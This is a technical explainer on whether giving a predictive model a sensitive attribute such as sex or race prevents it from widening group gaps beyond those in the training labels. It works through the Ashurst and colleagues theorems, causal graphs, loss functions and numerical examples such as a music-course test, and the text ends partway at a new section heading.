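# Giving a model the sensitive attribute as an input: how it stops introduced disparity, what it costs and where it fails

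## Group gaps in the data and in the predictions

Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, how likely someone is to succeed in a job, repay a loan or fall ill. Developers fit these models to records of past cases, which usually differ between groups. An employer may have hired men more often than women, or one racial group may have repaid its loans at a higher rate than another. The model's predictions will normally reproduce part of the difference. They can also differ more between groups than the records do, or differ where the records show no difference.

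*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under common ways of training, a best-possible model has no incentive to widen the gap between groups if it receives the sensitive trait, such as sex or race, as an input. This counts against the habit of leaving such traits out as a precaution, though in some settings the law requires leaving them out. The result holds only under the paper's exact definitions of "best-possible", "incentive" and "gap".

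### The parts of a prediction problem

Suppose an employer wants to predict which applicants would pass its hiring test before paying to run it. It has files on earlier applicants. Each file records the applicant's test result, which is the label, Y, that the model is trained to predict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail). The file also contains the features, X, such as degree subject and work history. It may also include the applicant's sex, which is the sensitive attribute, A, a trait on which unequal treatment is suspect. A is coded as 0 or 1.

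The model uses its inputs to compute a prediction, Ŷ, which may be a number between 0 and 1 or a yes or no. An aware model receives both X and A, while a blind model receives only X.

Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that researchers often call the label Y the "true outcome", although the term means only that somebody observed or measured it. If Y recorded whether a manager hired a person, instead of whether the person passed a test, it would reflect any prejudice the manager had.

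### Measuring the gap

The group gap in a quantity V is the difference between the two groups' averages:

gap(V) = E(V | A = 1) − E(V | A = 0)

Here E(V | A = 1) is the average of V among people with A = 1. The technical papers call this difference the average total variation. V can be the label or the prediction, so the same formula measures the gap in the data and in the model's predictions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give an example in which an employer accepts four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants. With women as group 1, the gap in the labels is 2/5 − 4/5 = −0.4, which is negative because women were accepted at a lower rate.

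Introduced disparity compares the size of the gap in the predictions with its size in the labels:

|gap(Ŷ)| − |gap(Y)|

Suppose a model looks at the same ten applicants and picks four men and one woman:

- Labels: 4/5 of the men, 2/5 of the women, a gap of size 0.4.
- Predictions: 4/5 of the men, 1/5 of the women, a gap of size 0.6.

The model has introduced a disparity of 0.2. A difference of zero means the model has reproduced the gap in the data, and a negative difference means it has narrowed the gap. Narrowing occurred when Kamiran and Calders fitted a decision tree, a model built from a sequence of simple questions, to census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The gap between men and women was 19.45 percentage points in the records and 16.48 in the tree's predictions, so the introduced disparity would be −2.97 points.

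Introduced disparity measures only how much larger the gap in the predictions is than the gap in the data, so a score of zero can mislead. A model that turned an advantage of 0.1 for men into an advantage of 0.1 for women would score zero, because the measure ignores which group has the advantage. A model that accurately copied a prejudiced manager's choices would also score zero. A gap in the labels doesn't prove that anybody discriminated, either. Kilbertus gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall because they had applied to more competitive departments, but a slightly higher rate within departments.

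Psychologists who studied educational tests had already come close to this idea. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) describes a rule that Marshall Jones set out in 1973. A test was "mean-fair" to a group if the group's average predicted score equalled its average actual performance, E(Ŷ | a) = E(Y | a). A model that is mean-fair to both groups cannot introduce disparity. The reverse does not hold, because a model that overrates everyone by the same amount is not mean-fair but leaves the gap between groups unchanged.

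### Loss functions and the best possible model

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction was once the label is known. Squared error is (Y − Ŷ)². Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no prediction and 0 for a right one.

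These losses reward different predictions. Say that 51 of every 100 mathematics graduates pass the hiring test, and that the model must give all of them the same prediction c. The average squared error is

0.51 × (1 − c)² + 0.49 × c² = 0.2499 + (c − 0.51)²

which is smallest at c = 0.51, the actual pass rate. The average cross-entropy is −0.51 log c − 0.49 log(1 − c). Its slope is zero where 0.51/c = 0.49/(1 − c), which again gives c = 0.51. Under zero-one loss the only choices are yes and no. A yes is wrong 49 times in 100 and a no 51 times, so the best rule passes every mathematician.

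A loss is expectation-matching (technically, "P-admissible") if the best prediction under it is the expected label given the inputs, E(Y | inputs). Squared error and cross-entropy have this property, but zero-one loss does not.

An example from Ashurst and colleagues shows how much the choice of loss can affect the group gap. Applicants hold degrees in either mathematics or statistics, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women studied mathematics. Mathematicians pass the test 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, whatever their sex. The pass rate is therefore 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women, a gap of 0.012. A model that sees only the degree and minimises squared error predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians. Its average predictions for men and women also differ by 0.012, so it introduces no disparity. Under zero-one loss, with the same applicants, data and feature,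 the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women, a gap of 0.6, and the introduced disparity is 0.588.

The same example shows that introduced disparity differs from two better-known fairness criteria. A model has calibration within groups if, among people of one group who receive the same score, the outcome occurs at a rate equal to that score. A model has equal error rates if it wrongly fails the same share of people who would pass in both groups, and wrongly passes the same share of people who would fail. For graded scores, the equivalent criterion is that people with the same outcome receive the same average score in both groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace equal error rates to work by Nancy Cole in 1973 and by Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick in 1976, long before machine-learning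 researchers rediscovered them.

The squared-error model for the hiring test is calibrated within groups, since mathematicians of either sex pass at 51%. But it gives men who pass a higher average score (about 0.506) than women who pass (about 0.494), because more of the men studied mathematics. Calibration within groups always rules out introduced disparity, because if every score is right on average within a group, the group's average score equals its average outcome, which is Jones's rule. Equal error rates give a weaker guarantee. Ashurst and colleagues proved that, with a yes-or-no label and predictions between 0 and 1, equal error rates keep the gap in the predictions from exceeding the gap in the labels, but the gap in the predictions can be smaller.

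An optimal predictor is a rule with the lowest possible expected loss, given the inputs it is allowed to use. Ashurst and colleagues say that a training set-up has an incentive for introduced disparity when every optimal predictor in that set-up shows introduced disparity. The word "incentive" does not imply that the developer intends the disparity or that the model aims for it. In the hiring example, it follows from arithmetic alone that the incentive is present under zero-one loss and absent under squared error.

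Real models fall short of the optimum because the data are limited or the model is too simple. Such a model can widen the gap even when the set-up creates no incentive for it, or may not widen the gap even when there is an incentive. Almost any set-up allows some bad predictor that introduces disparity, so the theory focuses on optimal predictors.

### Causal graphs

Whether an optimal predictor widens the gap depends on how the attribute, the features and the label hang together. Researchers draw these relations as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The hiring test is a chain:

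sex → degree → test result

Sex and test result are associated in the population, but sex affects the result only through the applicant's degree. Once the degree is known, also knowing the applicant's sex doesn't improve a prediction of the result.

Two variables are also correlated when they share a cause. For example, musical aptitude raises a student's scores on tests at the start and end of a music course. The two scores are correlated even though neither causes the other, and the correlation disappears among students of equal aptitude.

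Common effects behave the opposite way, and they are what causes trouble for blind models. Two unrelated causes become associated when we look only at cases with a particular value of their shared effect. Statisticians call this conditioning on the effect, and they call the effect a collider because the arrows from the two causes meet there.

Ashurst and colleagues build an example around the music course. Half of the women and half of the men have high aptitude, so sex does not predict aptitude. The initial test is biased against women. Every man with high aptitude passes it, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among students with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass. In the causal diagram, both sex and aptitude therefore have arrows into the initial test result.

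Among 1,000 women, 50 of the 500 with high aptitude fail and 475 of the 500 with low aptitude fail, so 50 of the 525 women who fail, or 9.5%, have high aptitude. Among 1,000 men, 475 fail, and none of them has high aptitude. A student's sex therefore helps predict aptitude once the initial result is known, although it didn't before. A blind model that receives the initial result has to give the same prediction to a woman and a man who both failed, even though the woman is more likely to have high aptitude.

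### Leaving the attribute out

The case for a blind model rests on the principle of equal treatment. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2022) traces this principle to the maxim "treat like cases alike", which Aristotle took from Plato. A blind model automatically satisfies one reading of the maxim, because two applicants who differ only in sex always get the same score.

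The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred discrimination by larger employers and by bodies that receive federal money, and critics immediately asked whether the tests used in hiring and education broke the new law. Hutchinson and Mitchell describe the first quantitative answer, which T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave in 1966. She called a test biased against a group if a single prediction formula for everybody, now called a blind model, gave that group scores that were consistently too high or too low. Her definition therefore already allowed for a formula that ignores race to be consistently wrong about a racial group. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of such errors, but later and larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted the grades of black students. In 1971 Robert Thorndike went further and argued that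 fair selection could use different formulas and cut-offs for different groups.

Machine-learning researchers later named the blind approach "fairness through unawareness". *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) defines it as a predictor that makes no explicit use of protected attributes. Such a predictor can still use them implicitly, through features that correlate with them. *Active Fairness Instead of Unawareness* (2020) attributes much of the practice to legal standards that require removing sensitive data, and argues that large datasets with many correlated features have made it obsolete.

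The difficulty is proxies, which are features that carry information about the sensitive attribute, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city or a first name does about sex. Lenders used proxies long before computers scored applicants. In redlining, they could refuse or restrict services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents were poor or were people of colour, without asking any applicant's race.

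Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, argued formally that removing all the discriminatory attributes from a database is "not enough" to prevent discriminatory rules from being extracted when background knowledge can link the remaining attributes to group membership. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, included "fairness through blindness" in a catalogue of discriminatory practices, as a safeguard that a determined or merely careless decision-maker can defeat. For example, deleting the fields for a Facebook user's sex and romantic interests would almost surely not hide who is gay, because a small study had already found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends revealed his own. Such "redundant encodings", they added, can have a discriminatory effect even when nobody knows they are there.

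To measure how much of the gap remains, Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on four datasets, with and without the sensitive attribute, and recorded the gap in the predictions in percentage points.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census of 2001 | 34.91 | 17.92 | −16.99 |
| Violent crime in US communities | 40.14 | 38.07 | −2.07 |
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 | −1.77 |
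| Census income | 16.48 | 16.65 | +0.17 |

In three of the four datasets, removing the sensitive attribute changed the gap little, and for census income the gap grew slightly. In the Dutch data it fell by almost half, so removal is not always ineffective. By 2012, then, researchers had good grounds to reject removal as a sufficient safeguard, because a gap remained afterward. The table does not test the separate claim that removal can itself push the gap beyond the one in the labels. Even without the attribute, the census income tree showed a smaller gap than the 19.45 points in its data.

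Proxies have become easier to exploit because language models can pick them out of ordinary prose. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 neutral résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes, but no names. The models they tested inferred sex with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) between 0.911 and 0.980, and ethnicity with scores between 0.925 and 0.997. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, removing the languages along with the other cues cut the ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130. The researchers had picked the cues from common stereotypes, so real résumés would probably reveal less. The models also favoured cues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

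A single line on a résumé can be enough of a cue to race. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) added membership of a college's alumni club to anonymous résumés, using either historically black colleges or mostly white ones. A college also signals prestige and region, as the paper concedes. But removing the models' internal representation of race significantly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models had inferred race and used it.

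But a proxy can reveal the attribute without changing the score. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only the prose about community life and interests. Nine models still identified the intended background 75.7% of the time on average. When the models rated the candidates' suitability, the scores of minority and Anglo versions of the same résumé differed by less than 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. A much larger difference appeared when the models had to choose between two candidates and could not declare a tie, but it disappeared when ties were allowed.

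## Why giving the model the attribute removes the incentive

When a developer deletes the sensitive attribute, a gap can survive through proxies. Deletion can also create a gap that is not in the labels, as the music course shows.

### The music test, worked through

A model must predict whether a student will pass the test at the end of the course, and its only feature is the result of an initial test. The set-up comes from *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019), and the numbers come from Ashurst and colleagues. Among both women and men, 95% of students with high aptitude pass the final test and 5% of those with low aptitude do. Half of each sex have high aptitude, so 50% of women and 50% of men pass, and the labels show no gap between the sexes. Only the initial test is biased, and it is biased against women with high aptitude.

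For 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the figures work out as follows.

| Sex | Initial test | High aptitude | Low aptitude | Expected final passes | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Failed | 50 | 475 | 71.25 of 525 | 0.136 |
| Women | Passed | 450 | 25 | 428.75 of 475 | 0.903 |
| Men | Failed | 0 | 475 | 23.75 of 475 | 0.050 |
| Men | Passed | 500 | 25 | 476.25 of 525 | 0.907 |

Under squared error or cross-entropy, the best prediction is the pass rate among people with the same inputs, so the best aware model predicts the four rates in the last column. A blind model can make only two predictions. Of the 1,000 students who fail the initial test, 95 pass the final one, which gives 0.095. Of the 1,000 who pass it, 905 pass the final one, which gives 0.905. The average predictions are then:

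- Blind model, women: 0.525 × 0.095 + 0.475 × 0.905 = 0.480
- Blind model, men: 0.475 × 0.095 + 0.525 × 0.905 = 0.520
- Aware model, women: 0.525 × 0.136 + 0.475 × 0.903 = 0.500
- Aware model, men: 0.475 × 0.050 + 0.525 × 0.907 = 0.500

The blind model introduces a disparity of about 0.04, although the labels are even. The aware model introduces none.

The paper's table contains an error that does not affect the theorem. Both the published AAAI version and the preprint give the aware model's prediction for men who failed the initial test as 0.01. It should be 0.05, because all of these men have low aptitude and 5% of low-aptitude students pass the final test. With 0.01, the men's average would fall to 0.481 and the aware model would show a gap of about 0.019, but the same table reports a gap of zero.

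The blind model's predictions are almost right for students who passed the initial test, so its gap comes almost entirely from those who failed. It gives everyone who failed the same prediction, which is 0.041 too low for the women, some of whom have high aptitude, and 0.045 too high for the men, none of whom do. Averaged over each whole group, the predictions are 0.020 too low for women and 0.020 too high for men. Cleary looked for this fault in the SAT in 1966, checking whether a single formula for everybody was consistently wrong about one group.

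The initial result depends on both aptitude and sex, but only aptitude matters for the final test. Ashurst and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to disentangle the two. A model given sex as an input can allow for its effect, so it treats a woman's fail as weaker evidence of low aptitude than a man's. The correction also lowers the prediction for women who passed, from 0.905 to 0.903.

### The proof

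Nothing in this result depends on the particular numbers. Suppose a model receives both the features X and the attribute A, and developers train it with an expectation-matching loss. The optimal predictor is then Ŷ = E(Y | X, A), and its average prediction in group a is

E(Ŷ | A = a)

= E( E(Y | X, A = a) | A = a )

= E(Y | A = a)

The second line substitutes the optimal predictor. Everyone in the group has A = a, so each member's prediction is the average label among group members with the same features. The third line applies the law of total expectation. If we split a group into subgroups and average the subgroups' averages, weighted by size, we get the average of the whole group. The women on the music course form two subgroups, with pass rates of 0.136 and 0.903. Averaging these with weights of 52.5% and 47.5% gives the women's overall pass rate of 0.5.

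Predictions and outcomes have the same average in each group, so gap(Ŷ) = gap(Y) and the introduced disparity is zero. It follows that if A is an input and the loss is expectation-matching, no causal graph is compatible with an incentive for introduced disparity (Corollary 14 of the paper).

The proof shows more than the corollary states. Each group's average prediction equals its average label, so the model is mean-fair in Jones's sense and cannot turn an advantage for men into an equally large advantage for women. The argument holds for any number of groups and does not require linear relations or a known causal graph. But the exact match also means that an optimal aware model never narrows the gap in the labels. If the labels reflect a manager's prejudice, the model's average predictions will reproduce the resulting gap in full.

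For a blind model, the optimal predictor is E(Y | X), and the calculation breaks down at the second line. The prediction for each set of features now averages over both groups, while the average we want runs over group a alone. The two match for every set of features only if

E(Y | X) = E(Y | X, A = a)

which means that learning the attribute would not change the prediction. This can happen in two ways. The attribute may have no further bearing on the label once we know the features, as in the hiring test, where sex affects the result only through the applicant's degree. Or the features may already reveal the attribute completely, in which case the blind model is blind in name only. Under these losses, then, a perfect proxy cannot introduce a disparity in an optimal model. The danger comes from features that depend on the attribute without fully disclosing it.

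### What a causal graph can rule out

A developer may know which variables influence which others before having data on how strong those influences are. Two theorems by Ashurst and colleagues show when this knowledge is enough to rule out an incentive for introduced disparity.

Both rely on a standard way of reading causal graphs. Suppose we know the values of some variables. A path between two other variables is open if we know none of its non-colliders and, for every collider on it, we know the collider or something downstream of it. Two variables with an open path between them are d-connected. Otherwise they are d-separated, and learning one tells us nothing more about the other. An input is "requisite" if it is d-connected to the loss when we know the prediction and all the other inputs. Roughly, a requisite input might still help to predict the label.

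Theorem 11 covers every loss function. A graph is compatible with an incentive for introduced disparity if and only if some requisite input is d-connected to A. In symbols:

some distribution on the graph gives |gap(Ŷ)| > |gap(Y)| for every optimal Ŷ

⇔ some W in req(inputs) is d-connected to A

To prove the "only if" half, suppose that no requisite input is d-connected to A. By an older result on decision problems, some optimal predictor uses requisite inputs alone. Those inputs are independent of A, so

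E(Ŷ | A = a) = E( E(Ŷ | req) | A = a ) = E( E(Ŷ | req) ) = E(Ŷ)

in every group. The first and last steps are total expectation, and the middle one uses the independence. The gap in the predictions is zero, which cannot be larger than the gap in the labels.

The "if" half requires an example for every graph that meets the condition. In one construction, a feature W always equals A, and the label is 1 with probability 0.51 when W is 1 and 0.49 when W is 0. Under zero-one loss the best rule predicts Ŷ = W, so the gap between the groups grows from 0.02 in the labels to 1 in the predictions. In another construction, the label is 1 for 60% of people and −1 for the other 40% in both groups. The feature equals the label for members of group 1 but is always 0 for members of group 0. If the predictor must output either 1 or −1, its best prediction for everyone in group 0 is 1, the more common label.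 The average prediction is then 1 for group 0 and 0.2 for group 1, whose labels the model predicts perfectly.

All-or-nothing predictions cause the introduced disparity in both constructions. Under squared error, the best model would predict 0.51 and 0.49 in the first and 0.2 for every blank in the second, and it would not introduce a disparity in either construction.

Theorem 13 accordingly gives a stricter test for expectation-matching losses. A graph is compatible with an incentive only if it meets the condition of Theorem 11 and two more:

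- A is not an input to the model.
- A is d-connected to the loss when we know the inputs.

The proof uses the law of total expectation. If A is an input, or if A is d-separated from the label given the inputs, then learning A would not change the prediction, so each group's average prediction equals its average label. Corollary 14 follows because a model that takes A as an input violates the first of the added conditions.

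The music test meets every condition. Its graph contains the path

sex → initial test ← aptitude → final test

The initial result is a useful input because aptitude affects both tests. Sex also affects the initial result directly, which makes that result a collider on the path from sex to the final test. The model opens this path by conditioning on the initial result. The path is otherwise closed, which is why the labels show no gap between the sexes.

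Theorem 11 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for an incentive to be possible, while Theorem 13 gives only necessary conditions. Neither shows that an incentive exists in a particular dataset. A graph that satisfies Theorem 11's condition has some distribution under which every optimal predictor widens the gap, but the developer's data may follow a different one. A blind model can meet all of Theorem 13's conditions and still narrow the gap.

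The graphical tests are therefore mainly useful for ruling out an incentive, while confirming that one exists requires data. An auditor could apply the tests to a system nobody has built yet, or to a company's secret model. For example, the auditor might know that ability influences both a test score and later job performance, even if they can't measure it.

### The value of knowing the attribute

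The last condition of Theorem 13 already had a meaning in decision theory. A variable has value of information if adding it to the inputs strictly improves the best performance a decision-maker can achieve. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved that a graph allows a variable to have value of information if and only if the variable would be requisite once it became an input. Earlier work had proved the "only if" half. The paper added the "if" half, which shows that no sharper test is possible using the graph alone.

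So, under an expectation-matching loss, leaving out the attribute can create an incentive for introduced disparity only when the attribute could have made the predictions more accurate. Blinding a model can therefore make it less accurate and also widen the gap, as it does on the music course.

The improvement in accuracy can be tiny, however. Adding sex to the music model removes the whole introduced gap but reduces mean squared error by only about 1%, from 0.0860 to 0.0851. A developer who tested the attribute only for its effect on overall accuracy might well discard it.

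Everitt and colleagues treated value of information more as a warning sign than as a reason to supply the attribute. In their example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends and affects grades only through the quality of the schooling. Race therefore has no value of information while the model has the school as an input. If the university removes that input, race gains value of information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a model with access to race would then use it and behave unfairly.

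The warning rests on a different standard, counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person's prediction would have been the same if their race had been different. An optimal model that used race in place of school would fail this standard, but its average prediction for each racial group would match that group's average grade, so it would introduce no disparity. Carey and Everitt worked on both papers, and the results are consistent because counterfactual fairness concerns any influence of race on the prediction, while introduced disparity concerns only a gap larger than the one in the labels. Which standard should govern admissions depends on whether it is acceptable to reproduce the existing gap in grades, which is not a mathematical question.

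When an unseen attribute has value of information, a model also has an incentive to reconstruct it from other inputs. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. It cannot observe physical activity, so it partly infers activity from a step counter. The paper also describes two universities that both use an applicant's choice of department to decide on admission. One wants to fill each department with the right number of students and has no use for the applicant's sex. The other secretly wants to alter the balance of the sexes, and may use the department as a stand-in for sex. The path from sex to admission is the same in both cases, and only the universities' objectives differ.

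In the music test, the blind model's gap arises because the model cannot distinguish women from men, not because it successfully infers their sex. The initial result is a weak predictor of sex, since women make up 52.5% of those who fail and 47.5% of those who pass. If some other feature revealed every student's sex, the gap would disappear.

### Linear forerunners and a later extension

Several years before the general theorem, *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) described the effect in linear models. Its example is an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a driver owns a red car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that uses only the colour of the car overcharges that group. In the linear case,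 a regression on both colour and race is equivalent to a regression on aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe. The paper concludes that leaving out race may introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world.

Chiappa and Isaac worked out the algebra for the music course. They let the final score be Y = γM and the initial score be X = αA + βM, where M is aptitude and α is the strength of the test's bias. Suppose that A is +1 for women and −1 for men, in equal numbers, and that aptitude is independent of sex, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best blind linear predictor is

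Ŷ = γβX / (α² + β²) = γβ(αA + βM) / (α² + β²)

which still contains A. The best aware predictor is

Ŷ = (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γM

Here the aware model cancels the bias exactly. For example, with γ = 1, β = 2 and α = −1, the initial score is 2M − A. The blind model multiplies this score by 0.4, which gives 0.8M − 0.4A and places women 0.8 below men of equal aptitude. The aware model multiplies the initial score by 0.5 and adds 0.5A, which leaves M.

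Corollary 14 extends this result to non-linear relations, but in a weaker form. In the linear example, the aware predictions are completely independent of sex, because the initial score and sex together reveal aptitude exactly. In the pass-or-fail version they do not, and only the average prediction is the same for women and men. A woman gets either 0.136 or 0.903, and a man either 0.050 or 0.907.

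The attribute may affect an outcome directly, through other variables, or through a shared cause. *Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) showed that, under suitable causal assumptions, each of these influences on the score that minimises squared error equals the corresponding influence on the true outcome. It also showed that turning the score into a yes-or-no decision can undo this match.

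### Equal error rates and calibration

Propositions 5 and 7 in the paper by Ashurst and colleagues link introduced disparity to the two better-known fairness criteria.

Proposition 5 concerns equal error rates. Take a yes-or-no label and scores between 0 and 1. Let s₁ be the average score of people whose label is 1 and s₀ the average for people whose label is 0, and suppose that both averages are the same in the two groups. A group's average score is then s₀ + (s₁ − s₀) × P(Y = 1 | a), and subtracting one group from the other gives

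gap(Ŷ) = (s₁ − s₀) × gap(Y)

Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the multiplier is at most 1 in absolute value and the gap cannot grow.

Proposition 7 reverses the roles of label and prediction. It assumes yes-or-no predictions, labels between 0 and 1, and a condition called sufficiency: people who receive the same prediction have the same average outcome in both groups. If these outcomes are r₁ after a yes and r₀ after a no, then

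gap(Y) = (r₁ − r₀) × gap(Ŷ)

and the gap in the predictions is at least as large as the gap in the labels. Sufficiency is weaker than calibration within groups, since it does not require the outcome rate to equal the score. That difference explains why calibration rules out introduced disparity while sufficiency allows plenty of it. The hiring test under zero-one loss satisfies sufficiency, with r₁ = 0.51 and r₀ = 0.49, and its gap is fifty times the gap in the labels.

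An optimal aware model is calibrated within groups, but its error rates can still differ between them. Among students who later pass the final music test, the aware model gives women an average score of 0.793 and men 0.866, compared with 0.790 and 0.867 from the blind model. Adding sex closes the overall gap but hardly changes the gap among students who pass, because the initial test remains less informative about women.

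The paper's appendix generalises the two propositions with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

The left side is how much dependence on the attribute the model has added. On the right, the first term measures how far the model is from equal error rates, and the second how far it is from sufficiency. This measure reverses the verdict on the music test. The aware model's four scores are all different, so each one reveals the student's sex, and the model has added one full bit of dependence. The blind model has added about 0.002 bits. Mutual information ignores the size of a difference, so it treats scores of 0.903 and 0.907 as fully revealing. Still, the comparison shows that the guarantee depends closely on group averages.

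### How often the gap appears in random models

Ashurst and colleagues tested how often a possible incentive produces an actual introduced disparity by generating random causal graphs with six variables and assigning random probabilities to them. They drew 1,000 models that met the condition of Theorem 11 and 1,000 that met the conditions of Theorem 13. The introduced disparity was greater than 0.01 in 20% of the first set under zero-one loss and in 16% of the second set under an expectation-matching loss. Changing the number of variables or the density of arrows made little difference.

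The paper treats this as evidence that an incentive arises in a large proportion of cases. By the same figures, at least four in five of the models that met the conditions introduced a disparity of at most one percentage point, if any. The drop from 20% to 16% doesn't measure the benefit of changing the loss, because the two samples met different conditions. Neither percentage estimates how common the problem is in practice, because randomly drawn probabilities need not resemble those of loan applicants or patients.

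### What the result assumes

The most important assumption is that the predictor is optimal. Corollary 14 promises nothing about a trained model that falls short of the optimum.

A model doesn't have to be fully optimal to match the group averages, though. Suppose training can shift all the predictions for group a by a constant c. The group's mean squared error, E( (Y − Ŷ − c)² | A = a ), is smallest when c equals E(Y − Ŷ | A = a), the average amount by which the predictions were too low. After this shift, the group's average prediction is correct even if many individual predictions are poor. Ordinary linear regression with an intercept and a term for A makes this adjustment automatically, but only for the people in the training data. Methods that penalise large coefficients may make only part of the shift.

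Giving the model the attribute removes the incentive only if the loss is expectation-matching and the prediction remains a graded score. Under zero-one loss, sex would not help the music model. Each of the four pass rates in the table is on the same side of one half as the blind model's prediction for that initial result, so the best rule is still to pass everyone who passed the initial test. That rule passes 47.5% of women and 52.5% of men, with or without sex as an input.

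The proof also assumes that the model is used on the same population it was trained on. Suppose the music school repairs its initial test, so that every high-aptitude woman passes it, but keeps the old aware model. Women's initial results would then match men's, with 52.5% passing, but the model would still correct for the old bias. Women's average prediction would rise to 0.538 while men's stayed at 0.500. The old blind model, applied to the same students, would produce no gap.

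## When leaving the attribute out widens the gap and when it narrows it

An optimal aware model reproduces the gap in the labels. Supplying the attribute therefore reduces the model's gap on the music course, where the labels are even. But where the labels have a large gap, a blind model often has a smaller one, and supplying the attribute then widens the model's gap.

### An identity for the blind model's gap

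For an attribute with two values, one identity shows which way the gap moves. It assumes an optimal model and an expectation-matching loss, and it uses three quantities:

- p = P(A = 1) is group 1's share of the population.
- e(X) = P(A = 1 | X) is group 1's share of the people with features X.
- d(X) = E(Y | X, A = 1) − E(Y | X, A = 0) is the difference between the groups' average labels among people with features X.

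The aware model makes two predictions for each set of features, one per group. The blind model predicts their average, weighted by e(X) and 1 − e(X). Compared with the aware model, it therefore scores members of group 1 too low by (1 − e(X))d(X) and members of group 0 too high by e(X)d(X). Averaging these errors over each group gives

E(Ŷ | A = 1) = E(Y | A = 1) − E[e(X)(1 − e(X))d(X)] / p

E(Ŷ | A = 0) = E(Y | A = 0) + E[e(X)(1 − e(X))d(X)] / (1 − p)

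Since 1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1/(p(1 − p)), subtracting the second line from the first gives

gap(blind predictions) = gap(labels) − E[e(X)(1 − e(X))d(X)] / (p(1 − p))

The last term, which we can call the blending term, comes from blending the two groups' predictions. It depends on how much the attribute would add to the prediction, d(X), and on how evenly the groups are mixed among people with the same features, e(X)(1 − e(X)). This weight is largest when half the people with those features belong to each group, and zero when the features reveal the group completely.

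On the music course, with women as group 1, p is 0.5. Among students who failed the initial test, e is 0.525 and d is 0.0857. Among those who passed it, e is 0.475 and d is −0.0045. Each result covers half the students and e(1 − e) is 0.2494 for both, so the blending term is

0.2494 × (0.0857 − 0.0045) / 2 / 0.25 ≈ 0.04

The labels have no gap, so the blind model's gap is 0 − 0.04 = −0.04, as the direct calculation found.

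### The sign rule

The effect of leaving the attribute out follows from comparing the blending term with the gap in the labels.

| Blending term | Gap in the blind predictions |
|---|---|
| Zero | Same as in the labels |
| Opposite sign to the label gap | Wider |
| Same sign, less than twice the label gap | Narrower |
| Same sign, exactly twice the label gap | Same size, but reversed |
| Same sign, more than twice the label gap | Wider, and reversed |

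If both groups have the same average label, any nonzero blending term creates a gap. Leaving the attribute out narrows an existing gap only if the group with the lower average label also tends to have lower labels among people with the same features. Even then, a blending term larger than the label gap puts the other group at a disadvantage.

In the Berkeley admissions data, leaving out the applicant's sex could widen the gap. With women as group 1, the label gap is negative. If women's slight advantage within departments remains after weighting, the blending term is positive. An optimal model given only the department would then predict a slightly wider gap than the one in the records, because it would not account for women's higher admission rate within each department.

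### The penalised degree

Ashurst and colleagues give an example in which leaving out gender narrows the gap. A model learns to predict the scores reviewers give job applicants, using only each applicant's degree. The reviewers give 5 points for a degree in either mathematics or statistics. They then unfairly add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women, so every man scores 6 and every woman 4. With women as group 1, the label gap is −2.

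Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and women 80% of the statisticians, with equal numbers in each subject. Under squared error, the blind model predicts the average score for each degree:

- Mathematics: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6
- Statistics: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4

Women's average prediction is 0.2 × 5.6 + 0.8 × 4.4 = 4.64 and men's is 5.36, a gap of −0.72. The identity gives the same gap. For both degrees, e(1 − e) is 0.16 and d is −2, so the blending term is 0.16 × (−2) / 0.25 = −1.28 and the gap is −2 + 1.28 = −0.72.

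An aware model would treat the two degrees equally, but it would predict 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. Supplying sex therefore increases the size of the gap from 0.72 to 2. Averaging out would give everyone 5, because it averages an aware model's predictions for each person over both sexes.

### Effects along particular paths

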